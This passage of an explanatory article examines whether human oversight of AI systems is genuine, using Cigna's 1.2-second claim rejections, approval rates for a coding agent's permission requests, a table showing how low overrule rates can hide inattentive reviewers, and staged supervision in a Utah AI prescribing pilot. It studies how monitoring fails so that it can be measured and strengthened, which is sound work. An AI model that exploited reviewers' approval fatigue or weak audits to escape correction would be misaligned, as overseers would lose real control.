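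David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, the supervision may not have been genuine. If the reviewers had at least a day and full authority to remove the school as a target, they met the criteria for latency and veto power. But they lacked a correct description of the building, so they could not make the informed decision that the proposed weapons standards require. Anyone who ignored the warnings bears more responsibility than a reviewer who never received them.

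### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the American insurer Cigna reportedly worked much faster than B. did. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) draws on internal company documents. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged because the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign off fifty claims.

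Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It has said that the software is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. Neither point explains how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds, and a patient who has already had the treatment may still have to pay for it.

Cigna's doctors spent almost the same time per case, on average, as the 1.25 seconds available to the operator of eight sales calls. The operator's system speaks unless someone stops it, whereas Cigna's doctors were in the loop, so rejections waited for their signatures. The doctors could have taken longer without any wrong rejections going out in the meantime, provided the company gave them the time.

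### How often users approve an agent's requests

AI agents that write software often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of "approval fatigue", in which users get so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company gave the figure when it introduced a mode in which another AI system screens the agent's actions, partly to reduce the fatigue of repeated approvals. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Anthropic's logs to compare new and experienced users. New users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

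Many users therefore seem to move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. Their supervision could improve if they save their attention for the actions that matter, or get worse if the agent does damage before they notice. The logs show how often users interrupted the agent, but not how many harmful actions they failed to interrupt.

### What a 2% overrule rate can mean

A 93% approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the requests may be harmless. Any low overrule rate is ambiguous in the same way. A reviewer will overrule 2% of outputs if the system errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches every error, but also if the system errs in 20% of cases and the reviewer catches a tenth of the errors. Rejecting one output in fifty at random gives the same rate.

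An organisation can tell these reviewers apart by planting outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many each reviewer catches, or by having an independent expert check a sample of the outputs each reviewer approved. The table shows the expected results.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of errors caught | All | One tenth | One fiftieth |
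| Overrule rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors remaining per 1,000 outputs | 0 | 180 | 98 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Errors found in 200 approved outputs | 0 | About 37 | 20 |

Planted errors measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes, while re-checks measure how many mistakes get past the reviewer. Planted errors must resemble real ones, and somebody must remove any that the reviewer approves before they take effect. The expert who re-checks a sample should not see the system's answer first, because such answers strongly swayed doctors in experiments.

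The system's error rate also helps in interpreting how often a supervisor corrects it. Pentagon data published in 2024 indicated that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. An analyst who corrected only 2% of Maven's labels at that time would have missed most of the errors, though the system has probably improved since.

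A complete log can record that a file was open for ten minutes, but not whether the reviewer was reading it or would have decided differently without the AI system. An undiscovered error looks the same in the log as a correct decision. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk in military AI is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

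The published cases are also a poor guide to what is typical. Insiders are more likely to talk to reporters about a 20-second check than about a careful one, and companies choose which of their figures to release.

### Prescriptions in Utah and chats in a statistics course

A prescribing pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 reduces supervision in stages. Nolla Health's AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

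The doctor reviews prescriptions before they take effect only in the first stage. After that, review comes later, so the doctor can correct a mistake but not veto the prescription. The first 100 patients are a small test. If the AI prescribed wrongly for 2% of patients, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no errors among the first 100. Even 500 flawless prescriptions would rule out only error rates above about 0.6%, and only if the doctors recognised every error.

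The Israeli army also relaxed its checks after examining a few hundred cases. But under Utah's plan, sampling continues, so doctors have a chance to notice if the system gets worse. The bigger difference is that the stakes are lower in Utah, because a doctor can usually replace an unsuitable acne cream.

Sampling still depends on people who are willing to keep reading. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. If every student had one conversation a week, that minimum would cover about a quarter of the conversations.

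The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the task repetitive and did not know whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the term it changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback first. The researchers used it once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one tutor realised they had judged similar behaviour differently in two chats.

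The researchers then changed the software. Tutors liked sharing interesting chats with one another and filtering conversations, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing connection between a supervisor's corrections and the system's behaviour. The study had only eight tutors and didn't count the errors they missed, so it can't show whether the happier tutors were also better supervisors.

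Tutors who choose the most interesting chats may find more problems, but the course can't use their sample to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. The course could assign two of each tutor's five conversations at random and let the tutor choose the other three. Over twelve weeks, that would produce 192 randomly chosen conversations, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.
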